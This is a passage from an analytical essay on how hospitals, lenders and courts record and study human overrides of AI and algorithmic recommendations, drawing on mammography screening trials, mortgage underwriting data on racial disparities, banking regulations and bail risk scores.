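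The 204 cancers are best treated as the most that the warnings can have added. Eisemann and colleagues slightly overstate the effect when they write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. Only one of the two radiologists used the AI software for 152,970 of the women, and the other may have spotted the same cancer and sent the case to the conference anyway. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe a workflow without this ambiguity, in which the AI was an additional reader on top of standard double reading and flagged cases for further review. They report 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. The 204 cancers in PRAIM come to 0.8 per 1,000.

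The 204 cancers show that the AI helped the radiologists. Whether the radiologists improved on the AI depends on the other 1,156 warnings, which they overrode. If every warning had gone straight to the conference, it would have had to discuss these cases too. Some may have been cancers, about 219 if they contained cancer as often as the accepted warnings did. The true number is probably lower, because the radiologists presumably rejected the less convincing warnings, but even a rate of 2% would mean 23 missed cancers. Most of these women would have had no further tests, so nobody could tell at the time how many had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check again after two to three years.

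**The "normal" tags that radiologists overrode.** The outcomes of these overrides are easier to see because the override leads to a test. Of 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group, radiologists sent 8,032 to the conference. The sites recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. Cancer was found in about 1% of these recalls, compared with 38% of recalls that followed a safety-net warning. The overrides therefore found one cancer for every 94 women recalled who did not have cancer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the programme weighs a cancer found early against an unnecessary recall.

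Because the system stored its tags, the researchers could also simulate a programme in which nobody reads the examinations tagged normal. Compared with standard reading, it would find 16.7% more cancers and recall 15% fewer women. When radiologists also read those examinations, the increase in cancers found was 17.6%. The simulation can't count cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, so it shows only the cancers that human review found among the examinations tagged normal.

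The tags may also have made radiologists less alert. In the AI group, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations tagged normal, compared with 2.3 per 10,000 in the comparison group. They spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 30 seconds on one without a classification. This would fit automation bias, but the detection comparison involves only 45 cancers, and the difference is of borderline statistical significance. The radiologists also chose which examinations to read with the AI, so the two groups differed from the start.

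### What the radiologists' choice leaves open

The study's main result was a 17.6% higher cancer detection rate in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the comparison group. The AI group also had slightly fewer recalls, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but this difference could be due to chance.

These are adjusted figures. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the raw recall rate was higher with the AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The finding that the AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the adjustment.

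The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists did something the researchers had not expected. They used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because the old software could enlarge all four images at once, and because the consensus conference ran more smoothly if everyone had used the same program. The switching filled the comparison group with the examinations most likely to contain cancer. It also means that some radiologists in that group had already seen that the AI had not tagged those examinations normal.

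Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting. They estimated the probability, e, that a given set of radiologists would read an examination with the AI software, depending on whether the examination was tagged normal. Each examination read with the AI counts for 1 − e, and each one read without it counts for e. For example, if a pair of radiologists read 90% of their normal-tagged examinations with the AI, each of those counts for 0.1 and each of the other 10% counts for 0.9. After weighting, the examinations read with and without the AI have the same mix of radiologists and tags.

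Adding age, breast density and screening round to the correction left the 17.6% unchanged. A placebo analysis, which should find no effect if the method works, gave 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

The correction treats all examinations without a "normal" tag alike, though some look much more suspicious than others. The two groups can be compared on this only because the system also stored its output for the comparison group, the women whose radiologists never used the AI. Among examinations not tagged normal, the AI rated 3.7% highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the comparison group. That imbalance would make the AI group's detection rate look somewhat better than it should. Differences between radiologists, which the study adjusted for, may explain the imbalance.

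MASAI, a randomised trial that Eisemann and colleagues summarise, avoids this problem because radiologists' preferences can't explain the differences between its groups. In the intervention group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. Cancer detection was 20% higher with the AI, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 50%, and recalls rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. These results support PRAIM's finding that AI-supported screening detects more cancers, but they give reason to doubt that it does so without recalling more women.

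However, MASAI compares two complete ways of running a screening programme, so the difference between them doesn't show whether radiologists improved the results when they disagreed with the AI. PRAIM's counts of accepted and rejected warnings are more informative about this, even though the study wasn't randomised.

### Truth that arrives late, or only for some patients

A biopsy confirms whether a woman has cancer, but women are unlikely to get one unless the programme recalls them. In PRAIM, about 42 of every 1,000 women came back for more tests and about 10 had a biopsy. The final paperwork on a diagnosis could take months, so the researchers waited at least 200 days after screening before counting cancers.

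Cancers that everyone missed are found later, either when they cause symptoms before the next screening (interval cancers) or at the next screening itself. A study that stops after 200 days will count almost all the women with these cancers as correctly cleared.

Longer follow-up changes the results considerably. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The first radiologist had flagged 43.7% of the cancers and the AI flagged 54.1%, with slightly more false alarms. Both detection rates are low partly because the count includes cancers that may have been invisible or absent at the time of the scan.

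The AI also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which suggests a large potential benefit if radiologists act on the flags. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 52% of the warnings they saw, so a programme that leaves the decision to them could gain much less than the AI's own accuracy suggests. Researchers working from old scans have to assume how often radiologists will act on a flag, but they can measure this in live use if the AI's output is recorded before any override.

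The same researchers then ran the AI silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites and found that the data had shifted enough to require recalibrating the AI's thresholds. A hospital that kept only "flagged" or "not flagged" would struggle to tell such a shift from a change in its patients. If it kept the underlying scores, it could apply the new threshold to old cases and compare them with new ones.

For many diseases, no decisive test ever settles the diagnosis. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that doctors can confirm an enlarged heart only by imaging, chest surgery or autopsy. The researchers instead had five experienced chest specialists each estimate the probability of disease from the X-ray and clinical history, and counted a disease as present if the average exceeded 50%.

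A panel can judge every patient, including those nobody tested, so it avoids the selective labels problem. But "accurate" then means "agrees with five specialists", who may all miss the same things. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other definitions, including one limited to clear-cut cases.

### Radiologists with and without the AI

Agarwal and colleagues used this panel to measure how the same radiologist reads the same scan with and without an AI, which PRAIM could not measure. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each scan came with an AI's probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was trained on about 225,000 X-rays and did not receive the clinical history.

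One group of radiologists read every case in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case so that they would forget it. Another group read each case first without the AI and then with it. Most participants never saw the same patient twice. The designs have different weaknesses, but their results largely agreed.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but they became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

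The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when they were confident that a disease was absent and did harm when they were uncertain. They also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened those of radiologists who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled a disease out.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

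log-odds after seeing the AI = d × log-odds from own reading + b × strength of the AI's evidence

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding them is the same as multiplying the odds. An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, so b was smaller than d. They also wrongly treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

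An invented case shows how the mistakes interact. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI has detected the same shadow. Its prediction would multiply the odds by 4 if it were independent of her reading, but it adds little to what she knows, so the correct multiplier is 1.2, which gives 23%. She gives the AI half the weight it would deserve as an independent witness (b = 0.5), which multiplies her odds by the square root of 4, or 2. Her estimate rises to 33%, which is too high even though she trusted the AI less than she thinks she should trust a second opinion.

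Telling radiologists to "trust the AI more" or "trust it less" is therefore not much help. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The radiologists did have something to add, since an ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than either alone.

This result may differ from PRAIM's because the two tools present their predictions differently. Vara's system shows a warning only when its confidence is high, and only after the radiologist has made a first judgement. The chest X-ray tool showed its probability every time, including the uncertain predictions that made radiologists' readings worse. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two studies differ in many other ways. The chest X-ray AI is also several years old, and a better one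 might strengthen the case for using the AI alone.

### When the human baseline moves

Getting used to an AI may change how doctors perform without it, which would shift the human-alone baseline. Two studies have looked for this effect in colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the live video.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the results. The study included only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI. In the three months before the centres began using the AI, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

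If the AI caused this drop, it is an example of the skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi define. In that case, a centre that started withholding the AI's output only now would overestimate how much the AI had added.

The Polish study is weak evidence that the AI caused the decline, because the periods were not randomly assigned and patients or seasons may have differed between them. A newer trial found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

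| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse once the AI was gone than before it arrived. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times their earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure, 0.69, is below that range.

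The studies counted different growths, and the doctors had used the AI for different lengths of time, so the results don't contradict each other outright. Most of the Norwegian doctors did about 100 to 300 procedures with it, which may be too few for habits to change. The safest conclusion is that doctors' unaided performance can change after they start using the AI, by an amount nobody can yet predict, and that hospitals should measure it before launch and at intervals afterwards.

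Neither study used a pre-override record. Both counted the growths doctors found but not the times the AI drew a box and the doctor moved on. A record of those times would show whether experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing because the AI pointed out only what they had already seen or because they ignored its boxes.

### What American rules require

The United States has a rule that requires some software to be able to record overrides. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. One criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), covers decision support. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software must let selected users export feedback data in a computable format,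 with at least these fields:

- the intervention, such as a particular reminder or warning
- the action the user took
- the user's feedback, if they gave any
- the user, the date and the location

This is a useful start because the "action taken" field can distinguish an accepted recommendation from an override. But the list doesn't include the patient, so an export with only the minimum fields can't be linked to an outcome. It also omits the software version and what the doctor planned to do before the intervention appeared. The rule requires software to have the function but doesn't require hospitals to collect the data or look at them.

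The more important limit is that the feedback function applies only to "evidence-based" interventions, according to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024). ONC classifies tools that learn relationships from training data separately, as "predictive" interventions. So the rule covers a reminder based on a published guideline, but not a machine-learning model that predicts sepsis, the kind of tool whose overrides most need studying.

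Since January 2025, developers of predictive tools have instead had to disclose 31 facts about each tool, including who built it, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. They also had to manage its risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that HTI-5, a deregulatory rule ONC finalised in October 2026, abolishes both duties. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January 2027.

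The feedback fields are separate from these disclosures and apparently remain, and predictive tools never had to produce override records, so HTI-5 has little direct effect on those records. It does make them more valuable, because a hospital that no longer receives a developer's accuracy figures has to find out for itself how often the tool is wrong, and stored outputs are the obvious place to start.

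The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device, including most imaging AI. Its long-standing rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. Like an overrides-only log, these reports don't show how many patients the device handled without incident. They also miss most failures whose harm isn't obvious at the time. A radiologist who overrides a correct AI result and overlooks a small tumour may never learn of the mistake, let alone report it as a fault in the device.

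In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how people interact with them, but the request does not require anyone to keep records. The American College of Radiology went further in 2026 by approving a practice parameter under which departments should keep an inventory of AI tools and their versions, monitor how well each performs, and decide in advance when they would switch one off.

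## What do lenders keep, and what has it shown about overrides?

Hospitals can mostly choose whether to study their overrides, but some European banks have to. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), lets banks with a supervisor's permission use their own models to sort borrowers into grades by risk. The grades help determine how much capital a bank must hold against its loans. Staff can override a grade, and Article 172(3) requires the bank to:

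- document the situations in which human judgement may override the model's inputs or outputs, and who approves this
- document the overrides and note who was responsible
- analyse how the loans with overridden grades performed
- include in that analysis the results of each person's overrides

A European bank must find out whether the people who override its model are good at it. The American rules for health record software also include the user's name among the fields, but they don't require anyone to use it.

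The regulation also requires the bank to assign a grade when it approves credit, so the bank knows how many grades its staff left unchanged. If it keeps each original grade beside the new one, its files are a full record of the grades before override. Article 172(3) doesn't explicitly require this, but it is hard to document an override without recording the original grade.

Grades also let a bank check overrides in both directions. If an analyst moves a company from a good grade to a bad one and the bank lends to it anyway, the bank still learns whether the company defaults. This largely avoids the selective labels problem, except when the bank turns a company away because of its new grade.

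Overrides of a model's inputs are easier to miss than overrides of its grade. Suppose an analyst thinks a company's profits were unusually high last year and enters a lower figure. The model then calculates a worse grade, and nobody changes it. Comparing the model's grade with the final grade will show no override, even though the analyst changed the outcome. The bank also needs the original input to work out what grade the model would have produced.

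**Judging individual analysts is difficult because defaults are rare.** Suppose an analyst overrides 40 grades a year, always moving companies to a grade with a 2% default rate. If the analyst's judgement is exactly right, the bank should expect four defaults in five years, but there is about a one in twenty chance of eight or more. A bank with 30 such analysts should expect one or two of them to have eight or more defaults by chance.

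The duty is also limited to ratings that banks use for capital purposes. If a model returns "refer" and an underwriter approves the loan without changing the borrower's grade, Article 172(3) doesn't apply to the approval. Nor does it apply to a lender that doesn't use internal ratings. The UK kept the wording of Article 172(3) after Brexit, at least as of 1 January 2024. The EU AI Act has separate rules for credit scoring.

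Article 172(3) doesn't require banks to publish their analyses either, so outsiders may have learned almost nothing from some of the best override records in lending.

### Testing a model before and after overrides

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes guidelines for applying the regulation, also expects banks to compare a model's performance before and after overrides. This compares how the AI performs alone with how a human performs using the AI.

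Suppose a model puts 1,000 companies in the same grade, and analysts move 100 of them to a worse one. Over the next year, 30 of the 1,000 default.

| | Companies | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in the model's grade | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Moved to a worse grade | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

The analysts clearly identified riskier companies. A common measure of this is how often a company that defaulted had a worse grade than one that didn't, counting ties as half. Before the overrides, all 1,000 companies had the same grade, so the score was 50%. Afterwards it was about 65%.

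Analysts can rank companies correctly and still misjudge their risk, because each grade also comes with an estimated probability of default. If they move 400 companies from a grade with a 4% estimate to one with a 1% estimate, and 2% of them default, the analysts were right to choose a safer grade but moved the companies too far. One bank described this pattern in a question to the EBA and suggested correcting the estimates when it appears.

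The bank mainly asked about replacing a model. EBA guidelines require banks to take overrides into account when they calibrate, which means setting each grade's probability of default from past default rates. In the table, the right figure for the model's grade is 2%, because the bank will apply it only to companies that analysts leave in that grade. But the bank argued that it couldn't apply old overrides to a new model, because analysts had made them in response to the old model's output and the new model might already include the information that prompted them. It added that redoing thousands of reviews for past years would be impractical and involve doubtful assumptions.

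These objections are good ones, because an override is a reaction to a particular output and nobody knows what the same analyst would have done with a different one. The EBA nevertheless answered that calibration should generally use the historical grades after overrides. If those grades are missing or no longer suitable, the bank has to record a deficiency, adjust its estimates as far as possible and add a margin of conservatism for the remaining uncertainty.

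That margin raises the estimated probability of default, so the bank generally has to hold more capital. Poor override records can therefore cost a bank money, so banks have a stronger incentive than most organisations to keep good ones. However, a bank can calibrate using only the final grades. If it discarded the model's original grades, it couldn't tell whether the analysts had helped.

### Approvals below the cut-off and declines above it

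Lenders often set a cut-off score for loan applications, but their staff can override it. A low-side override approves an applicant the system would reject, and a high-side override declines one it would accept.

A lender can follow up only the low-side overrides, and it should compare their default rate with that of loans just above the cut-off. Suppose 7% of low-side overrides default, compared with 8% of loans just above the cut-off and 3% of all approved loans. A manager who compares the overrides with all approved loans will wrongly tell underwriters to stop making them, even though they default less often than the riskiest loans the lender makes on the system's advice.

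The lender can also compare the outcomes of overrides with the system's predictions. If the system predicted that 10% of those applicants would default and 7% did, the underwriters picked better ones than the score would suggest. But the underwriters may also have required a smaller loan or a guarantor. In that case the 7% partly reflects those terms, and the same people might have defaulted more often on the loans they asked for.

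High-side overrides leave the lender with no repayment record of its own, because it declined the applicants. It can sometimes use credit bureau records to see whether they repaid another lender, but this evidence is incomplete because some never borrowed and others borrowed on different terms. A report on "override performance" therefore usually covers only the overrides that led to approvals.

### Nine million mortgage applications

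American mortgage data show how much such a report can miss. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires many lenders to report the mortgage applications they receive, including those they deny. Since 2018, lenders that use an automated underwriting system have also had to report which system they used and what it recommended. The government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac run the most common systems, and the Federal Housing Administration has its own.

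For 2026, the rule exempts institutions with assets below $59 million from reporting, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers it. Lenders that made fewer than 500 ordinary mortgages in each of the previous two years don't have to report the newer fields, such as credit scores.

The system's recommendation is also confidential. The CFPB publishes loan-level data from about 4,768 lenders for 2025, but first modifies the data to protect applicants' privacy (Orrick, *CFPB announces 2025 HMDA mortgage lending data now available*, 2026). A journalist or rejected applicant can't use the public files to find out how often a particular bank overrides its system.

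Three Federal Reserve economists did have access to the confidential data. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used them to study racial discrimination. The 2024 working-paper version by Bhutta and colleagues covers nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, all for standard 30-year fixed-rate loans. The system would have denied 6% of them and lenders denied 10%. Lenders denied about 7% of the applications that the system recommended and about 60% of those it didn't. For every 1,000 applications, that works out at roughly:

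| | Lender approves | Lender denies |
|---|---|---|
| **System recommends approval (940)** | 874 | 66 |
| **System doesn't recommend approval (60)** | 24 | 36 |

Lenders overrode the system in about 9% of cases, and almost three-quarters of those overrides were denials. A lender that tracked every approved loan would still learn nothing about those denials.

The mortgage reports contain the AI output and the final decision for millions of cases, but they also omit repayment, so they can't show which of the 24 approvals were wise.

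An analyst can split the disagreements by direction without seeing any individual cases. The difference between the lenders' and the system's denial rates equals high-side minus low-side overrides, and the disagreement rate is their sum. So

high-side overrides = (disagreement rate + lender denial rate − system denial rate) / 2

For Black applicants these rates were 15%, 18% and 14%, which gives 9.5% of all applications. For White applicants they were 8%, 8% and 5%, which gives 5.5%. Among applicants the system recommended, lenders turned down about 11% of Black applicants and 6% of White applicants. Anyone can calculate these results from the three published rates, but rounding makes them approximate.

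### Denials that aren't really overrides

Many of the 66 denials probably had little to do with an underwriter distrusting the system.

Lenders normally run an application through the system before they finish checking it. Suppose an applicant says she earns $6,000 a month and owes $2,400 a month in debt payments, including the new mortgage. Her payments are 40% of her income, and the system recommends approval. The underwriter then finds that she can prove only $4,800 of income, which raises the share to 50%, and denies the loan. If the system would also have rejected her at 50%, the underwriter and the system don't disagree, because the two decisions were based on different income figures.

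The same thing happens when an appraiser values the house below the agreed price. A lender could separate these cases by rerunning the system on the verified facts and keeping both results. The first result shows what the underwriter had to work with, and the second shows whether the underwriter really disagreed with the system. If the file has only one result, an analyst may credit good judgement to an underwriter who only checked a payslip.

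Other denials come from company rules, which the industry calls overlays. A lender may refuse everyone with a credit score below 640, even if the government-backed system would accept some of them. An underwriter who applies that rule isn't exercising judgement, so a lender that wants to know whether human review is worth paying for should count its own rules as part of the automated process and look at what underwriters add beyond them.

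The approvals in this national data are ambiguous too, in the same way as "refer" recommendations. The study counts anything short of an "accept/eligible" recommendation as a denial by the system. But a system can withhold that recommendation because a loan doesn't qualify for a particular government programme, rather than because the borrower is too risky. A bank that keeps such a loan on its own books hasn't necessarily overridden an assessment of risk.

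### Using a race-blind system as a benchmark

The automated systems can't use an applicant's race or ethnicity, or stand-ins such as neighbourhood, so their recommendations can help show whether lenders treat similar applicants differently. The table gives the gap in denial rates between each group and White applicants, in percentage points. A positive number means the group was denied more often.

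| | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders, all applicants | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lenders, same recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lenders, same recommendation and similar recorded risk | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| System, all applicants | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| System, similar recorded risk | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The fourth row shows that if lenders had followed every AI recommendation, the Black–White gap would have been 8.5 points instead of 9.1. Together, the overrides widened the gap by only 0.6 points.

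That seems to conflict with the second row, which shows that lenders denied Black applicants 4.3 points more often than White applicants with the same recommendation. Both can be true because lenders also approve some applicants the system recommended rejecting. A negative recommendation raised the chance of denial by about 53 points (from 7% to 60%). Black applicants received one 8.5 points more often, which accounts for about 4.5 points (53% of 8.5) of the lenders' gap. That is roughly half of the gap, and most of the rest is the 4.3-point difference between applicants with the same recommendation.

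Those 4.3 points could come from biased overrides or from overlays. If lenders require a higher credit score than the system does, and Black applicants have lower scores on average, the rule will exclude a larger share of them even if every underwriter applies it evenly. Bhutta and colleagues therefore compared applicants who also had similar credit scores, incomes, debts and loan sizes relative to home value, allowing for differences between lenders, counties and months. The gap fell to 2 points.

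The remaining gap appeared in both kinds of override. Among applicants who looked alike in the data, lenders were more likely to deny minority applicants the system had recommended approving, and more likely to approve White applicants it had not.

The last row of the table shows that Black applicants were 1.5 points less likely to get a positive recommendation from the system than White applicants who looked the same in the mortgage data. Race isn't an input to the system, so the difference must come from an input that the mortgage data leave out, such as savings. If lenders are stricter than the system about savings, that could also explain some of the lenders' 2-point gap.

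To test this, the economists measured the strictness of each of the 100 largest lenders by how often it denied White applicants with a given risk profile. The strictest third had a Black–White gap of 3.8 points after adjustment, compared with 0.7 for the most lenient third. Applicants to the strict lenders didn't look riskier in either the recorded data or the system's recommendations. The economists conclude that tough rules about unrecorded risks explain at least part of the gap, so the 2-point figure overstates unequal treatment.

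The evidence about overlays is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out unequal treatment by underwriters. A lender that denies more people also gives its staff more opportunities to treat people unequally, which could produce the same pattern. The savings explanation is also weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants, for whom the system's adjusted gap is close to zero.

For those groups, lenders often gave "verification" or "incomplete application" as the reason for the additional denials. That is consistent with facts changing after the system scored them. But a loan officer can also cause an incomplete application by helping one applicant find a missing tax form and leaving another to work it out alone. The denial would then look justified on paper, and the unequal treatment would have happened before the underwriter opened the file. In a survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were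 nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of delays.

A race-blind system is also a limited benchmark because it can still put some groups at a disadvantage, for example if their credit histories contain less reliable data. Bhutta and colleagues deliberately leave this aside and test only whether lenders treat people with the same risk factors differently. Their results are good evidence that most of the denial gap doesn't come from biased overrides, but they don't show that the system's own 8.5-point gap is fair.

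### Did the stricter lenders choose well?

The study also offers some evidence on whether overriding the system reduced defaults. The economists matched 48 lenders to public records of government-backed loans and counted how many loans fell at least 60 days behind within a year. Stricter lenders had fewer late loans. The difference shrank but remained after adjusting for credit scores, debts and loan-to-value ratios, so stricter lenders were apparently screening out risks that don't appear in the data.

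The late-payment rate would not have fallen if the additional denials had been random, so the lenders' stricter standards apparently contain useful information. But doing better than random denials is only weak evidence for the value of human review, because a lender could also reduce defaults, perhaps by more, by tightening the system's cut-off until it rejected as many people. Researchers used that kind of comparison to test New York's bail judges. The same comparison would be hard to make with the mortgage reports, because they contain the system's recommendation but not a risk score that an analyst could use to move the cut-off.

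The economists also had to compare lenders, because they couldn't link late payments to individual applications. Each lender's results reflect both its overlays and its underwriters' judgement, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

Even a reduction in defaults might not justify the denials. The government bears most of the credit risk on these loans, and each additional denial may turn away someone who would have repaid. The economists suggest that tougher standards may not be entirely justified for such loans, given how heavily those standards fall on minority applicants.

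### Pressure to report less

The mortgage data may soon cover fewer lenders. Executive Order 14393, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026), directs the CFPB to consider raising the asset threshold so that more "smaller banks" are exempt. The order defines these as banks with less than $100 billion in assets, which includes some that most people would consider very large. It doesn't name a new threshold or specifically mention the automated recommendation.

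According to Mondaq's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks*, a court might decide that the CFPB can't change the asset test by regulation because Congress set it by statute. The CFPB's regulatory agenda, released on 6 July 2026, doesn't settle whether the agency will try. A summary of the agenda by the law-firm blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists many mortgage rules but none on this reporting. However, the agenda was apparently current only to 13 January, two months before the order.

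Lenders also want to drop some of the fields. The Mortgage Bankers Association asked the CFPB to remove "non-useful and burdensome" data points and to raise the reporting threshold from 25 loans to 100, MBA Newslink reports. America's Credit Unions proposes cutting data points that go beyond what the statute requires and reducing updates after a decision, in *HMDA review is a chance to tailor requirements, reduce burdens*. Fewer updates would do little harm to override studies, which need to know what the underwriter saw before the decision.

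The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC) replies that lenders already collect most of these facts to underwrite and sell the loans. That is a strong argument for keeping the automated recommendation in particular, since the lender's computer has already produced it. Bhutta and colleagues would have had no benchmark without it.

### What American bank supervisors stopped asking for

Until April 2026, American banks also had official guidance to review overrides. OCC (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said that management must review reports on its credit scoring models, "including the performance of overrides". It listed "excessive overrides" among the problems examiners had found. Broader guidance from 2011 asked banks to examine why staff overrode their models and to track the results. It treated frequent or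 consistently successful overrides as a sign that the model might need revision.

The 2011 approach is sensible. If underwriters keep improving on a score because they know which local employers are closing, the bank should probably add that information to the score.

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the 1997 bulletin. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, doesn't contain the word "override".

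| | Old guidance (1997 and 2011) | New guidance (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Banks should track how they perform | Not mentioned |
| Outcomes | Check the model and the overrides | Compare model outputs with real results |
| Main audience | 1997: national banks using credit scores | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Generative AI | Written before it existed | Excluded |

The new guidance keeps some of the old idea in more general terms. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes and using feedback from the people who work with the model. It also recommends testing the quality of expert judgement where a model's design relies heavily on it, but this covers judgement built into the model, not an underwriter's disagreement with the result. A bank could follow all of this advice and know how accurate its model is without checking whether its staff make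 the decisions better or worse.

The new guidance also "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and banks won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The old guidance wasn't law either, so the difference is partly in tone. But the old guidance did say that banks should look at their overrides, and an examiner could cite that sentence to a bank that never had. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

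Good lenders will presumably keep tracking overrides, because bad overrides cost them money. They also need to know whether their staff make exceptions more readily for some groups than for others, since lending discrimination is still illegal. Lenders that never found the reports useful, perhaps because they recorded only the approvals, are the most likely to stop.

The new guidance's exclusion of generative AI and AI agents may matter more over time. If a language model drafts a recommendation to lend and an underwriter rewrites it, the guidance doesn't cover the draft or the changes, and the bank is left to choose suitable controls under its own risk management. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including these systems.

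## What do courts, prisons and police keep when they use risk scores?

Judges and police officers don't lose money on bad overrides as lenders do, though the public may blame them if someone they considered safe commits a serious crime. Nobody blames a judge for jailing a person who would have come back to court, because nobody finds out. Officials therefore have less reason than lenders to check their overrides, and a personal reason to err on the strict side.

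Most of the risk tools that courts, prisons and police use add up points for facts such as age and previous arrests, then sort the total into a few levels of risk. A fixed rule turns the level into a recommendation, such as release before trial, closer supervision or police protection. An official can depart from the tool by changing an answer, changing the level or making a different decision.

Criminal justice has essentially no general regulations on using risk assessments, according to *Judging Risk*, a law review article on how judges use them. Practice varies by tool.

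| Tool | Is the original result kept? | What an override takes | Who has examined the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail score in a mid-Atlantic US city | Yes, with the report the judge read | Judges may override for any reason | Academic economists |
| Bail score in Kentucky | Yes | A stated reason | Academic economists |
| US federal probation score (PCRA) | Yes | A supervisor's approval, and often a written justification | Researchers, including the courts' own |
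| Spanish police score (VioGén) | Apparently | Officers can raise the score by hand | The government refused an outside audit |
| Catalan prison score (RisCanvi) | Apparently | Staff can change the result | An auditor the government hired |

"Apparently" means that somebody has counted how often officials changed the result, which is hard to do without both versions.

### Sixty-two judges and the score they overrode

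The most informative court study is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). It covers 37,855 bail cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large, unnamed city. The data include the scores, recommendation, judge and decision for each case. For people released before trial, the data also include who missed court or was arrested again.

The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new crime. It recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for new crime, about 16% of defendants, and releasing everyone else, often with regular check-ins. Judges overrode 54% of the detention recommendations and 12% of the release recommendations, or 18% overall.

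Before the judge decided, the pretrial officers who prepare the risk report could also override the tool. They recommended departing from it in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention, and needed a supervisor's approval to do so. This city's reports showed the tool's recommendation and the officer's separately. A court that stored only one final recommendation would mistake some officers' opinions for the tool's. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people in pretrial work across eight American jurisdictions, also describes officers who can override the tool.

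A judge may override the tool simply because she is stricter than its designers. To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they imagined the algorithm releasing the 85% with the lowest scores. They then calculated:

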